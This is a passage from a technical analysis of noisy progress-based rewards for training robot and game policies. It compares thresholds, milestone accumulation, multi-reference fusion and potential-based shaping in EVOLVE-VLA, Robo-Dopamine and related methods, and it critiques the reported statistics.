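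In each game, the agent had a written walkthrough divided into short instructions such as "climb down the middle ladder". A version of CLIP, fine-tuned on expert play, measured how well the agent's behavior matched the current instruction. This similarity score was added to the game's own reward. Huang and colleagues tested two existing designs. Pixl2R uses only the latest image, while ELLM- uses changes across several images.

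The graded scores lowered performance. In Minigrid, an agent scored 24.9 without them, 12.4 with Pixl2R and 19.4 with ELLM- on a measure that combines success rates across sub-tasks. The similarity scores were often high for the wrong behavior. They stayed high when the researchers negated the instruction or cut off half of a two-part task, and agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

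To study these errors separately, Huang and colleagues replaced CLIP with simulated rewards based on the agent's exact position in *Montezuma's Revenge*. All the agents in the table also received a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The second column shows how often they escaped through the correct door. The third shows how quickly they learned, where higher values mean faster learning.

| Instruction reward | Reached the exit | Learning speed |
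|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Accurate | 100% | 0.608 |
| Also pays near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Ignores the order of instructions | 16.7% | 0.051 |

With the reward that ignored the order, agents kept walking toward the final door without first getting the key. Huang and colleagues treat the agent without an instruction reward as an extreme case of false negatives, since every correct step goes unrewarded. That agent did much better than the agents rewarded for false positives, so they conclude that false positives are worse than false negatives.

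That conclusion depends on the reward for unfamiliar states, which kept the agent learning when the instruction reward was absent. PPO without either reward never reached the exit. A robot policy trained only on a critic's score also lacks a reward for unfamiliar states, so it learns nothing if the critic rejects every success.

In a second comparison, false negatives again did less harm than false positives. One reward model didn't reward a percentage of the correct targets, and the other added small rewards at the same percentage of map locations. The second model made more errors, because a map has many more locations than targets.

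They also give a theoretical argument that treats the extra reward as an estimate of future reward. If the estimate is never too high, they can put an upper limit on how much it distorts the final policy. If it is too high in some places, that limit no longer holds, because the policy may learn to visit those places more often and collect more inflated estimates. This doesn't prove that false positives always do more damage, but it shows how a policy could come to exploit a systematic error.

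### How their threshold worked

Huang and colleagues set the cut-off with a *calibration set* of examples in which the behavior is known to match the instruction. They aimed for a cut-off that at least 90% of these examples would pass. When the similarity reaches the cut-off, the agent earns a single reward of 1 and moves on to the next instruction.

Their pseudocode doesn't match this description, because it sets the cut-off near the 90th percentile of the correct examples' scores, which only about 10% of those examples would pass. But the CLIP-based models recognized 95% to 98% of correct examples in the test data. The actual cut-off must therefore have been low enough to pass most real successes, unlike that of a critic that recognizes at most four successes in 100.

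They also reduce the reward for instructions that the model marks as complete too often. If $p(l)$ is the share of time steps at which the model considered instruction $l$ complete in the previous round of rollouts, the reward is

$$r=\max\left(\mathbf{1}[\text{similarity}\ge\hat q]-p(l),\,0\right)$$

Here $\hat q$ is the cut-off, and the bracketed term is 1 if the similarity reaches it and 0 otherwise. If the model marks "climb the ladder" as complete 60% of the time, the reward for it drops from 1 to 0.4. Huang and colleagues derive this reduction from *mutual information*, a measure of how much the agent's behavior reveals about which instruction it is following. A signal that appears most of the time, whatever the agent does, gives little information about the instruction.

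| Game and reward model | No instruction reward | Graded | Threshold | Threshold and frequency term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid, Pixl2R | 24.9 | 12.4 | 31.2 | 37.5 |
| Minigrid, ELLM- | 24.9 | 19.4 | 29.7 | 33.6 |
| Montezuma, Pixl2R | 0.151 | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.162 |
| Montezuma, ELLM- | 0.151 | 0.150 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Crafter, Pixl2R | 16.8 | 9.40 | 10.7 | 7.95 |
| Crafter, ELLM- | 16.8 | 10.8 | 11.1 | 9.42 |

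Huang and colleagues report that the threshold alone improved scores by 36.5% on average. Most of this improvement comes from Minigrid, where the gains were 151% and 53%. The average gain in the other two games was less than 4%. Minigrid is also the only game in which the threshold alone clearly beat using no instruction reward.

The frequency term helped in Minigrid and *Montezuma's Revenge* but hurt in Crafter, where the agent must repeat some actions, such as drinking water, to survive. The best result in *Montezuma's Revenge* came from combining the full method with a novelty reward. With Pixl2R, this combination scored 0.267, compared with 0.174 for the novelty reward alone. In Crafter, it scored 11.0, well below the 19.7 for the novelty reward alone.

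### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compared thresholds with different graded rewards. The original versions of Pixl2R and ELLM- reward the agent at every step until the total for an instruction reaches 2.0, then move on to the next instruction. An agent can collect the full reward by lingering somewhere that looks roughly right. The thresholded version removes this incentive by giving the reward only once. Huang and colleagues say the earlier methods already required a minimum score, so the switch to a single reward may have mattered as much as the cut-off. EVOLVE-VLA's graded reward is a single number for the whole rollout, so lingering doesn't increase it unless the score itself rises.

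The thresholds also cover different amounts of work. Huang and colleagues apply theirs to each instruction, and their walkthrough for *Montezuma's Revenge* has 97 instructions. An agent that completes 20 earns more than one that completes five, so the total reward still reflects partial progress. Bai and colleagues give an entire rollout a single yes or no. A robotics version of Huang and colleagues' approach would reward the tin and the carton separately.

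The starting policies also differ. Agents in Huang and colleagues' games fail most of the time, so there are many chances for a false positive and few for a false negative. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such difficult tasks may exaggerate the harm from false positives. The OpenVLA-OFT policy already succeeded in most of its attempts on LIBERO-Long, so rejecting good attempts is the more common risk there. In the made-up example, the strict cut-off was the best of the three at a 10% success rate and the worst at 86%.

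Whether a cut-off helps with systematic errors depends on where the misleading scores fall relative to it. Suppose the critic gives 0.6 to a carton hanging above the basket and 0.9 to a completed placement. If no rollout in the group completes the task, a graded reward favors the hovering attempts, and the policy may learn only to hover. A cut-off of 0.8 prevents this by giving those attempts no reward, but it also removes a signal that might have led the policy toward placing the carton. Huang and colleagues note that rewarding partly correct behavior can help exploration.

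In the earlier example, hovering scored 0.90 and a completed placement scored 0.85. A threshold of 0.88 would reward only hovering. A threshold of 0.80 would reward both equally, which removes the extra reward that the graded score gives hovering. A threshold can therefore cancel a small ranking error if both scores fall on the same side of it, but the policy can't learn from that reward to place the carton rather than hover, because both earn the same amount.

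The frequency term would probably not help in EVOLVE-VLA. Each task has one instruction and each rollout gets one yes-or-no reward, so subtracting $p(l)$ only rescales the rewards, and GRPO's normalization cancels the rescaling. The term can matter only when the agent earns rewards for several instructions or the training algorithm preserves the size of the reward.

Two newer methods train a VLA policy during deployment without relying on a thresholded progress score. TT-VLA (Liu, 2026) rewards progress step by step, and *Trust Your Instincts* (2026) uses the policy's own confidence in place of an external reward. Their results therefore don't resolve the disagreement.

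Anyone who wants a threshold can choose it from labeled rollouts instead of guessing. With 100 successes and 100 failures, the size of Bai and colleagues' validation set, an estimated $J$ of 0.38 would have a standard error of about 0.07, which is precise enough to rule out a cut-off that rejects nearly every success. With several tasks, each might need its own sample and cut-off, and someone would have to repeat the labeling as the policy improved.

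## How does accumulating progress across steps steady the reward?

EVOLVE-VLA replaces a single comparison between a rollout's first and latest images with a series of comparisons over shorter intervals. Bai and colleagues found the single comparison unreliable on tasks with several sub-goals, because superficial changes in the scene can mislead the critic, which may also miss progress partway through the task.

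### The milestone rule

At the start of a rollout, the algorithm stores the first image as a milestone and sets its progress estimate $v$ to 0. It then stores another milestone at regular intervals, for example every 64 time steps. Each time, VLAC compares the current image with the previous milestone and outputs a score $c$ between −100 and 100. The estimate becomes

$$v_i = v_{i-1} + (100 - v_{i-1})\,\frac{c_i}{100}$$

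A score of 40 therefore closes 40% of the remaining gap. Three scores of 40 raise the estimate from 0 to 40, then 64, then 78.4.

The rule multiplies each VLAC score by the remaining gap because VLAC's training labels measure progress as a share of what was left. Zhai and colleagues had already used the same formula to chain the scores when they tested how well VLAC orders video frames. Bai and colleagues use the result to train a policy.

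If VLAC is accurate, its scores rise as the task advances, because each score is a share of the progress that remains. For a task completed in eight equal steps, the correct scores are 12.5, 14.3, 16.7 and so on up to 50 and 100, and each adds exactly 12.5 points to the estimate. The rule has been described as having diminishing returns, since the first score of 40 adds 40 points and the third adds only 14.4, but this happens only if the critic's scores don't rise to reflect how little is left. If it gave 12.5 at every step, the estimate would be 65.6 when the task was complete.

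The same number, $v/100$, serves as the reward and as the value that the algorithm checks against the stopping threshold.

The published pseudocode calls the critic more often than it stores milestones, but $v$ changes only at milestones, so the calls in between affect neither the reward nor the stopping decision. If the arm places the carton 40 steps after the last milestone and then runs out of time, the placement earns no reward. The actual software may fix this by computing a provisional estimate between milestones. The pseudocode also uses the current image as the reference at each milestone, where the previous milestone must be intended.

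### Random errors along the chain

The effect of errors is easier to see in the remaining gap than in $v$ itself. Each score multiplies the gap by $1-c_i/100$, so after $k$ milestones

$$1-\frac{v_k}{100}=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{c_i}{100}\right)$$

The order of the scores doesn't matter. For example, scores of 10, 20 and 60 leave a gap of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288, so the estimate is 71.2. A score of 100 makes the gap zero, so one mistaken 100 ends the rollout with full reward.

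Suppose every correct score is $p$, written as a fraction, and the critic's errors are independent with standard deviation $e$. An error in one score changes the final gap by that error times the other $k-1$ factors, each of which is about $1-p$. There are $k$ such contributions, and their variances add, so the standard deviation of the accumulated estimate is about

$$e\sqrt{k}\,(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With $p=0.4$ and $e=0.2$, this is 0.20 after one milestone, 0.17 after two and 0.125 after three. (The exact figure after three is 0.13, because the errors also multiply each other.)

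The scatter falls quickly here because each step closes a large part of the gap. The table compares this case with a task that advances by an eighth at each milestone and with a rollout in which the arm moves but makes no progress. All three use the same approximation and $e=0.2$.

| Milestones so far | Every score 40 | One eighth of the task each time | No progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
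| 3 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.53 |

On the slower task, the scatter in the estimates grows before it shrinks. For a rollout that makes no progress, it keeps growing, and after eight milestones roughly one such rollout in five would have an estimate above 50%. Accumulated rewards are therefore steadiest for rollouts that nearly finish and least steady for those that make no progress.

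GRPO uses only the reward differences within a group, so a smaller scatter helps only if those differences shrink proportionally less. Suppose one rollout should score 40 at each of three milestones and another should score 50 at each. Their accumulated estimates are 78.4 and 87.5, a difference of 9.1 points with a scatter of about 10.5, so the ratio of difference to scatter is 0.87. At a single milestone, the difference is 10 points and the scatter is 20, for a ratio of 0.5. The chain compresses the real difference along with the noise, but averaging three independent scores raises the ratio by a factor of $\sqrt 3$.

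If the second rollout is better only at the last milestone, the estimates are 78.4 and 82, and the ratio drops to about 0.3. The two earlier scores then add noise but no information about which rollout is better.

The long comparison is the more relevant alternative because it is meant to measure the same total. It would also put the first pair of rollouts 9.1 points apart. If its scatter were 20 points, the same as for each score in the chain, the ratio of gap to scatter would be 0.46, about half the chain's.

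### When the errors aren't independent

This advantage depends on the errors being independent. There is reason to doubt that they are, because every milestone image appears in two comparisons, first as the current image and then as the reference. Suppose the true progress at two successive milestones is 40% and 64%, but the critic puts the first at 50%. Its first score is then 50% instead of 40%, and its second is 28% instead of 40%, because going from 50% to 64% covers 28% of what seemed to be left. The accumulated estimate after both steps is still 64%.

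If the critic scored each image separately and then subtracted the scores, errors about intermediate images would cancel completely. But the accumulated estimate would then equal the score from comparing the first image with the last, so the milestones would add nothing. The chain can be more accurate only if VLAC can detect something by comparing nearby images that it can't detect by comparing distant ones, such as the carton moving from the table into the gripper. Comparing VLAC's chained and direct scores on the same rollouts would show how far this is true.

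A systematic error grows along the chain. If every score is 10 points too high, a rollout that achieves nothing reaches 57% after eight milestones, because $1-0.9^8=0.57$. The same error in a single long comparison would give it 10%. Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, doesn't remove the inflation, because a completed rollout is already at 100% and can't rise. The gap between complete failure and complete success shrinks from 100 points to 43, so random errors become larger relative to it. If only some behaviors, such as hovering above the basket, get the extra 10 points, the chain also inflates their rewards relative to the others.

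### Late setbacks

Because VLAC's scores can't go below −100, one milestone can at most double the remaining gap to 100%. At 95%, the gap is 5 points, so the next estimate can't fall below 90%, even if the arm drops the carton on the floor. Under VLAC's labeling formula, a fall from 95% to 50% should score −900, far below the −100 limit.

The opposite happens early in the task. A rollout at 10% has a gap of 90 points, and doubling that gap would put the estimate at −80%. Bai and colleagues state that $v$ lies between 0 and 100, which implies a floor at zero, but their pseudocode doesn't include one. A floor would also make the order of the scores matter. Starting from 0%, a score of −50 followed by +50 gives 25% without a floor and 50% with one, while the reverse order gives 25% either way. For a rollout that achieves nothing, the floor would remove some of the negative errors and keep the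 positive ones, so the estimate would drift upward.

Tan and colleagues avoid both problems by making a negative score remove a share of the progress achieved so far. The table shows both updates for the same scores.

| Estimate before | Score | EVOLVE-VLA's update | Robo-Dopamine's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −100 | 90% | 0% |
| 95% | −50 | 92.5% | 47.5% |
| 50% | −50 | 25% | 25% |
| 10% | −50 | −35% | 5% |
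| 10% | −100 | −80% | 0% |

Robo-Dopamine's critic was trained to produce scores that fit its own update rule, and VLAC's scores have a different meaning for backward changes. EVOLVE-VLA, which uses VLAC, therefore couldn't adopt Robo-Dopamine's rule without retraining VLAC or converting its scores.

Bai and colleagues present the small late losses as an advantage because they keep one pessimistic score from wiping out the estimate. They do help when the score is wrong, since a mistaken −100 at 95% would cut the estimate to zero under Robo-Dopamine's update. But EVOLVE-VLA's rule subtracts just as little for a real drop as for an imaginary one, so the policy could earn credit twice for the same work. After the drop, the estimate is still 90%. If the arm picks the carton up again and VLAC scores that at +50, the estimate returns to 95% and may cross the stopping threshold while the carton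 is still in the air.

### Adding scores and subtracting them

If we simply add up $k$ pairwise scores with independent errors, the error of the sum grows with $\sqrt k$, so a scatter of 0.2 per score becomes 0.57 after eight. VLAC's scores also don't add up to a completion level. For the task with eight equal steps, the correct scores sum to 2.72, and the last one supplies more than a third of that.

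*Agentic-VLA* (Jin and Zhang, 2026) gives each score its own target, which makes adding the scores more reasonable. A language model divides the instruction into sub-goals, about four per task on LIBERO-Long, and VLAC compares the images from the start and end of each one. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores. A sub-goal's weight falls as the policy achieves it more reliably, which also reduces the noise from sub-goals the policy has mastered. The errors in the remaining scores still add up, and a person or program must decide where each sub-goal begins and ends.

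Another approach gives each image an absolute progress value $p_t$ and rewards the change, $p_t-p_{t-1}$. Over a rollout, these rewards sum to the last value minus the first because the intermediate values cancel. The error in the sum therefore doesn't depend on the number of steps. If each value has an independent scatter of 0.2, the sum has a scatter of 0.28 after eight steps or eighty. All rollouts in a GRPO group start from the same state, so they largely share the error in the first value. Comparing them removes most of that error and leaves a scatter of about 0.2 from the last value. The drawback is that the total reward again depends on a judgment of the final image, and nothing offsets a mistake there.

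For the errors to cancel, the algorithm must also add the rewards. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced TT-VLA, which also uses changes in VLAC's progress estimates as rewards but updates the policy during a single attempt. It credits each action only with the change that immediately follows and ignores later rewards. Each update therefore contains the errors of two progress values, a scatter of 0.28 in the example, while the real change in one step may be only a few hundredths. A misleading image still causes errors of opposite sign in two successive rewards, but they don't cancel because the rewards go to different actions. Liu and colleagues chose this design because one attempt doesn't contain enough data to train a value network, and because they considered GRPO's repeated rollouts too slow for a robot that must adapt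 while it works.

*WEVO* (2026) goes further in one variant by discarding negative changes, so the reward is $\max(0,\,p_t-p_{t-1})$. The stated purpose is to reduce sensitivity to small fluctuations in the progress score, but nothing now cancels the positive fluctuations. If an arm stands still and its progress values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average reward is about 0.028 per step, or 0.23 over eight steps. An arm that moves an object back and forth would also earn reward on each forward movement. The same variant adds the rollout's final outcome to its training target, which should limit this problem but doesn't remove the incentive from the progress term.

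### The sampling test

Bai and colleagues compared four ways of choosing images on LIBERO-Long.

| Images compared | Critic calls | F-score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and latest | 32 | 0.04 | 88.3% |
| Four, evenly spaced | 96 | 0.09 | 90.1% |
| Eight, evenly spaced | 224 | 0.17 | 89.3% |
| Fixed milestones | 32 | 0.20 | 91.3% |

The call counts suggest that the method using evenly spaced images repeats all its comparisons each time it checks progress. If the algorithm checks 32 times per rollout, four images require three comparisons per check, or 96 in all, and eight images require seven, or 224. The old comparisons can't be reused because the evenly spaced images change as the rollout gets longer. Milestones stay fixed, so the algorithm can keep the earlier total and make one new comparison per check.

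This saving matters over a training run. Jin and Zhang report that EVOLVE-VLA needed about 53,800 rollouts to reach 90% success on LIBERO-Long. At 32 calls per rollout, that is 1.7 million comparisons, and at 224 calls it would be 12 million. The rollout count is only a rough guide, because the same table also gives a count for SimpleVLA-RL to reach 90%, but their main results show it finishing at 87.7%.

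The success rates don't follow the F-scores. Going from four to eight evenly spaced images nearly doubled the F-score, but the success rate fell by 0.8 points. The F-score's cut-off may explain part of the mismatch, since GRPO doesn't use one.

The milestone rule may also produce low totals. Reaching 90% takes five scores of 40 or about eight scores of 25, so a critic that scores slightly low could keep a completed rollout below the cut-off. The best F-score is only 0.20. If success is the positive class, the estimator correctly identified between 11 and 22 of the 100 successes in the validation set, and it could reach 22 only by also classifying every failure as a success. If the stopping threshold is at a similar level, most successful rollouts continue until the time limit.

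The differences in success rate are also small, given that each rate is based on about 500 attempts. The gap between milestones and the two-image comparison is 3.0 points, with a standard error of 1.9, and the 0.8-point gap between four and eight images means very little. Milestones beat the imitation-only policy's 85.8% by 5.5 points, with a standard error of 2.0, which is harder to attribute to luck. There is therefore fairly good evidence that training with the accumulated reward helped, but weaker evidence that accumulation was the reason.

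Tan and colleagues ran a comparable test on three physical-robot tasks. Chaining scores from one image to the next gave a 70.0% success rate, and comparing every image with the first gave 65.7%. As on LIBERO-Long, chaining did only slightly better. Their full method combines the chain with comparisons to the initial and goal images, and it reached 85.0%. They attribute the chain's weakness to errors that build up over long rollouts.

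### Lengthening the rollouts in stages

The last improvement in EVOLVE-VLA comes from *progressive horizon extension*. Bai and colleagues divide training into stages, each with a longer time limit than the one before. In the basket task, early rollouts might end soon after the arm should have placed the tin, and later ones would leave enough time for the carton too. The critic and the accumulation rule stay the same.

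They expect this to help partly because a shorter rollout contains fewer comparisons, so errors have less chance to build up. By the earlier calculation, the benefit depends on the rollout's progress. If a rollout achieves nothing, the scatter grows steadily, so ending it early limits the noise. But if a rollout progresses steadily through eight milestones, the scatter is higher at the third than at the seventh. The starting policy already succeeded in 85.8% of its rollouts, so shortening them would probably not have reduced the noise in most cases.

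They also argue that ending rollouts earlier helps credit the right actions. Under GRPO, fumbling a carton can count against a neat placement of the tin earlier in the same rollout. If the rollout ends before the policy handles the carton, the reward depends only on the earlier actions. The policy can also earn a reward for part of a task it can't yet complete, then practice joining the parts together.

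An early time limit also favors speed. Two rollouts that would both complete the task get different rewards if one has placed the tin by the time limit and the other is still reaching for it. When episodes run at full length, a policy that has learned to work faster has more time left to retry a failed grasp, which may account for some of the gain. Comparing how long successful rollouts take before and after the staged training would test this.

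Progressive horizon extension raised the success rate from 91.3% to 94.4%. The 3.1-point gain has a standard error of 1.6, so it is suggestive but could still be luck. The complete method's advantage over the imitation-only policy is much clearer, at 8.6 points with a standard error of 1.9.

### Would a second training run give the same result?

Those standard errors reflect only the limited number of test attempts. A second training run might produce a somewhat better or worse policy, but Bai and colleagues' tables give only one figure for each method. Jin and Zhang appear to measure this variation between runs. They list EVOLVE-VLA among the methods "reproduced with our settings" and report averages and standard deviations over five random seeds, including 94.4% ± 1.2 on LIBERO-Long.

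But their averages match the original results to the last decimal on all four suites. Even if the original figures were exactly the true averages, the averages of five new runs with the reported spreads would match all four less than once in 10,000 tries. Jin and Zhang also list "progress" values of 0.04 and 0.20 for two simpler methods, and these equal the original F-scores for the two-image and milestone methods, although progress and F-scores measure different things. So it is unclear whether the averages come from independent runs, and the spreads are weak evidence of how repeatable the method is.

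If we accept the spreads, they are reassuring because they leave little room for variation between training runs. Testing a policy with a 94.4% success rate on 500 attempts produces a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points by itself, and the total is only 1.2.

Even a repeatable gain wouldn't show that the progress critic was essential. *Trust Your Instincts* trains without one. It rewards rollouts for resembling the one in which the policy was most confident of its actions, or confident rollouts from earlier in training. The paper reports an average success rate of 97.2% for policies that output discrete actions, the kind EVOLVE-VLA uses. EVOLVE-VLA averaged 95.8% over the four LIBERO suites. The training setups may differ, so the 1.4-point difference doesn't establish which method is better. Still, a policy that already succeeds most of the time can apparently improve a good deal by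 repeating its more typical behavior, and this could explain some of EVOLVE-VLA's gain.

### Starting from one demonstration

That explanation works less well when the policy usually fails. Bai and colleagues also started from the policies trained on a single demonstration per task.

| LIBERO suite | One demonstration | After EVOLVE-VLA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 65.1% | 73.4% | 8.3 |
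| Object | 40.1% | 70.0% | 29.9 |
| Goal | 57.2% | 64.7% | 7.5 |
| Long | 15.1% | 37.1% | 22.0 |

The average across the four suites rises from 44.4% to 61.3%, a gain of 16.9 points. The paper reports a starting average of 43.6% and a gain of 17.7 points, which doesn't match its four starting rates. The standard error for each suite is about 3 points. The gains on Object and Long are far beyond chance variation in testing, and those on Spatial and Goal are between two and three standard errors.

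Training with the critic compensated for only part of the missing demonstrations. Imitation alone averages 89.2% with 50 demonstrations per task, and EVOLVE-VLA closed a little under two-fifths of the gap to that score. Accumulating progress also leaves much of the critic's error, since the simulator's success signal improved the same starting policy much more on LIBERO-Long than the critic did.

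### Tasks without demonstrations

In the hardest test, Bai and colleagues took a policy trained on 50 demonstrations of each LIBERO-Long task and used it on the LIBERO-Object tasks, for which it had no demonstrations. It never succeeded at first, but after training with the accumulated reward it succeeded in 20.8% of attempts. That is clearly above zero whether we use the standard error from testing, which is about 1.8 points, or the 2.7-point spread between runs that Jin and Zhang give, though the source of that spread is again in doubt.

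A success-only reward couldn't have started this process, because every group would have contained only failures. The accumulated reward can still favor the rollout that came closest to picking up the right object, and enough such updates may produce a first success. Bai and colleagues suggest that the two suites share some basic movements, so the policy probably had to redirect skills it already had rather than learn to grasp from scratch.

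The final rate is still about half the 40.1% that a policy gets from imitating one demonstration per task. With 50 demonstrations, imitation reaches 90.1% according to the main results table, but 96.6% according to the text.

The experiment may also have used more task-specific information than "no demonstrations" suggests. When discussing future work, Bai and colleagues write that the reward model "still benefits from task-specific context" and that better critics would eliminate the need for in-context examples. The critic was therefore probably given a reference demonstration of each task, even though the policy wasn't. Someone deploying the method on a new task might still have to record a demonstration for the critic, and could also use it to train the policy by imitation.

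## What other methods make noisy progress scores usable?

EVOLVE-VLA adds each milestone score to a running total and makes no later comparison that could correct the total. Robo-Dopamine compares each image with the previous image, the image from the start of the rollout, and a picture of the finished task. It then converts each comparison into an estimate of overall progress and averages the three estimates.

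### Three reference images

If $\Phi_{t-1}$ is the previous averaged estimate and $H$ is the critic's hop, the three new estimates are

$$\Phi_I=\Phi_{t-1}+\Delta_t,\qquad \Phi_F=H(s_{\text{start}},s_t),\qquad \Phi_B=1+H(s_{\text{goal}},s_t)$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the change in progress implied by the hop from the previous image. Progress starts at zero, so the hop from the initial image is itself an estimate of overall progress. The hop from the goal image is negative. For example, a hop of −0.3 means the task is 70% complete.

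The three estimates tend to go wrong at different points in the task. Comparing the current image with the previous one can detect small changes, such as the gripper closing on a carton, but its errors accumulate. Comparisons with the initial and goal images don't accumulate errors, but the initial image looks less like the current one as the task advances, and the goal image looks least like it at the start. Near the end, the goal image is the most useful of the three because it differs little from the current image.

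If the three errors were independent and equally large, averaging would reduce the scatter to 58% of its original size. But the same model makes all three comparisons, and all three include the current image. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the scatter falls only to 82%. A carton hidden behind the arm may bias all three comparisons in the same direction, and averaging can't remove an error they share.

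Fusion also limits how long an old error lasts, because each step starts from the previous average. Suppose that average is 30 points too high. If the next three hops are accurate, only $\Phi_I$ inherits the error, so the new average is at most 10 points too high, and the one after that about 3.

In Tan and colleagues' tests on three physical-robot tasks, the success rate was 85.0% with fusion, 70.0% with chaining alone, and 62.5% with the goal image alone. If each figure comes from 60 attempts, as in their generalization test on three tasks, the 15-point gap between fusion and chaining has a standard error of about 7.5 points. Fusion probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

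### When the estimates disagree

Tan and colleagues expect the policy to reach scenes that the critic has never seen, where false high scores could attract it. They observed that the initial-image and goal-image estimates usually agree in familiar scenes and diverge in unfamiliar ones. An optional version of their method therefore makes smaller updates when the two disagree. It computes

$$\bar\Phi=\frac{\Phi_F+\Phi_B}{2},\qquad w=\exp\left(-\alpha\left(\frac{|\Phi_B-\Phi_F|}{\bar\Phi}\right)^2\right)$$

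and then updates the estimate with

$$\Phi_t=\Phi_{t-1}+\frac{w}{2}\left(\bar\Phi-\Phi_{t-1}+\Delta_t\right)$$

(The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) The sensitivity $\alpha$ was 20 in their simulation experiments.

Suppose the previous estimate is 0.50 and $\Delta_t$ is 0.10. The initial-image estimate is 0.60 and the goal-image estimate is 0.64, so their mean is 0.62. The difference of 0.04 is 6.5% of the mean, which gives a weight of 0.92. The new estimate is 0.50 + 0.46 × (0.12 + 0.10), or about 0.60. Plain averaging would give 0.61.

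Now suppose the carton hangs above the basket. The comparison with the initial image gives 0.90, while the comparison with the goal image gives 0.40 because the basket is still missing a carton. The two scores differ by 77% of their mean, 0.65, so the weight is about 0.000007 and the estimate stays at 0.50. Plain averaging would have raised the estimate to 0.63.

The rule is much stricter early in the task because it divides the difference between the two estimates by their mean. Estimates of 0.80 and 0.85 get a weight of 0.93, but estimates of 0.05 and 0.10 get a weight of 0.0001. Tan and colleagues chose this because they consider precise guidance critical at the start. However, ordinary scatter of a few percentage points could keep the progress estimate at zero until the robot has made substantial progress, which would leave the policy with almost no guidance until then. A real setback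 can also go unrecorded if it makes the two estimates disagree.

The weight doesn't help when both estimates are wrong in the same way. For example, if the arm blocks the view and both comparisons give 0.90, the weight is still 1. Tan and colleagues' ablation study doesn't include a version without the consistency rule, so its benefit is unknown.

### The semantic trap

Once a critic estimates progress at every step, an obvious reward is the change in progress, $\Phi_{t+1}-\Phi_t$. Without discounting, these changes sum to the final progress minus the initial progress. But many training algorithms multiply a reward that comes $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Each intermediate value $\Phi_t$ is then added with weight $\gamma^{t-1}$ and subtracted with weight $\gamma^t$, so part of it remains:

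$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(\Phi_{t+1}-\Phi_t)=-\Phi_0+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi_t$$

The policy therefore earns reward for time spent at high progress. Tan and colleagues call the result a *semantic trap*, in which the robot reaches a nearly finished state and stays there.

Under the formula, finishing the task earns more than waiting at 0.8, because a completed task has a progress of 1. The policy gets trapped at 0.8 only if the last step is risky or the critic scores completion too low. Suppose the arm holds the carton at 80% progress. An attempt to place it succeeds 60% of the time, and otherwise the carton falls out of reach and progress drops to 40% for good. Trying changes progress by 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.04 on average, so the policy does better by holding on to the carton. With a success-only reward, holding earns nothing and trying earns 0.6 on average.

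In the same three-task ablation, success fell from 85.0% to 41.3% when Tan and colleagues removed their remedy for the trap. They report that the robot reached "good-enough" states and stagnated. The naive formula also lacks a reward for completion, so if the ablation used it as written, the missing reward may account for much of the drop.

### Why potential-based shaping cancels out

The remedy is *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It keeps the task reward and adds

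$$F_t=\gamma\Phi_{t+1}-\Phi_t$$

where $\Phi$, the *potential*, is the progress estimate. The only difference from the naive reward is the $\gamma$ in front of the new value. Written out, the discounted sum is

$$(\gamma\Phi_1-\Phi_0)+(\gamma^2\Phi_2-\gamma\Phi_1)+\dots+(\gamma^T\Phi_T-\gamma^{T-1}\Phi_{T-1})=\gamma^T\Phi_T-\Phi_0$$

The sum now *telescopes*, meaning its intermediate terms cancel exactly. If the terminal state's potential is zero, only $-\Phi_0$ remains. This is the same for every rollout from a given start, so the added terms can't change which policy is best.

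For example, with $\gamma=0.9$, a rollout whose progress goes from 0 to 0.4 to 0.8 before it ends gets shaping rewards of 0.36, 0.32 and −0.80. After discounting, they are 0.36, 0.288 and −0.648, which sum to zero. The shaping still helps an algorithm that learns step by step, because the policy gets a positive reward right after a useful movement. It also removes the incentive to wait, because each step spent at 80% progress gives a negative shaping reward (−0.016 with $\gamma=0.98$).

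The guarantee holds only if the critic stays fixed during policy training. Otherwise, the value added at one step may differ from the value subtracted at the next. The shaping formula and the training algorithm must also use the same discount factor. The terminal potential must be zero, or the policy earns reward for ending at high progress. *Event2Reward* (2026) meets these conditions with a frozen progress model. Its progress scores must also fall when the robot undoes earlier work, or the shaping rewards harmful actions when they occur.

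Tan and colleagues' proof assumes an endless rollout, in which the last term shrinks to zero, but a physical rollout ends. With the discount factor of 0.98 from their physical-robot experiments, 13% of the final potential remains after 100 steps unless the software sets it to zero.

The potential must also depend only on the state. A fused estimate depends on earlier estimates as well as the current image, so two rollouts can reach the same scene with different potentials. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) handles this by including the image history and the estimator's memory in the state.

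### The task reward still matters

Shaping preserves the best policy for the task reward, even if that reward is wrong. With an oracle reward for completion, a critic that scores hovering too highly may slow learning, but it doesn't make hovering the best policy.

Tan and colleagues have no oracle on the physical robot, so they give a task reward of 1 when the same critic's estimate reaches 0.95, which is again a success threshold on a noisy score. If the critic gives 0.96 to a carton hanging above the basket, the robot gets the "gold" reward for hovering, and the shaping preserves that incentive. If the arm blocks the view and a completed placement scores 0.85, the robot gets no gold reward for it.

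### Shaping under GRPO

Exact shaping can be useless with GRPO for the same reason that it is safe. All rollouts in a group start from the same state, so shaping adds the same amount to each rollout's total reward, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's mean. A group of failures still produces no update, even if one rollout placed the tin and another never touched it.

Xu and colleagues trained simulated robots with each of four versions of their critic, using GRPO and a discount factor of 1. If the shaping had canceled in every rollout's total, all four versions would have provided the same training signal, but average success rates ranged from 72.2% to 86.8%. Rollouts that ran out of time may have kept their final potential, or the software may have computed advantages step by step. Chance may also explain some of the variation, because Xu and colleagues trained each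 version only once per task.

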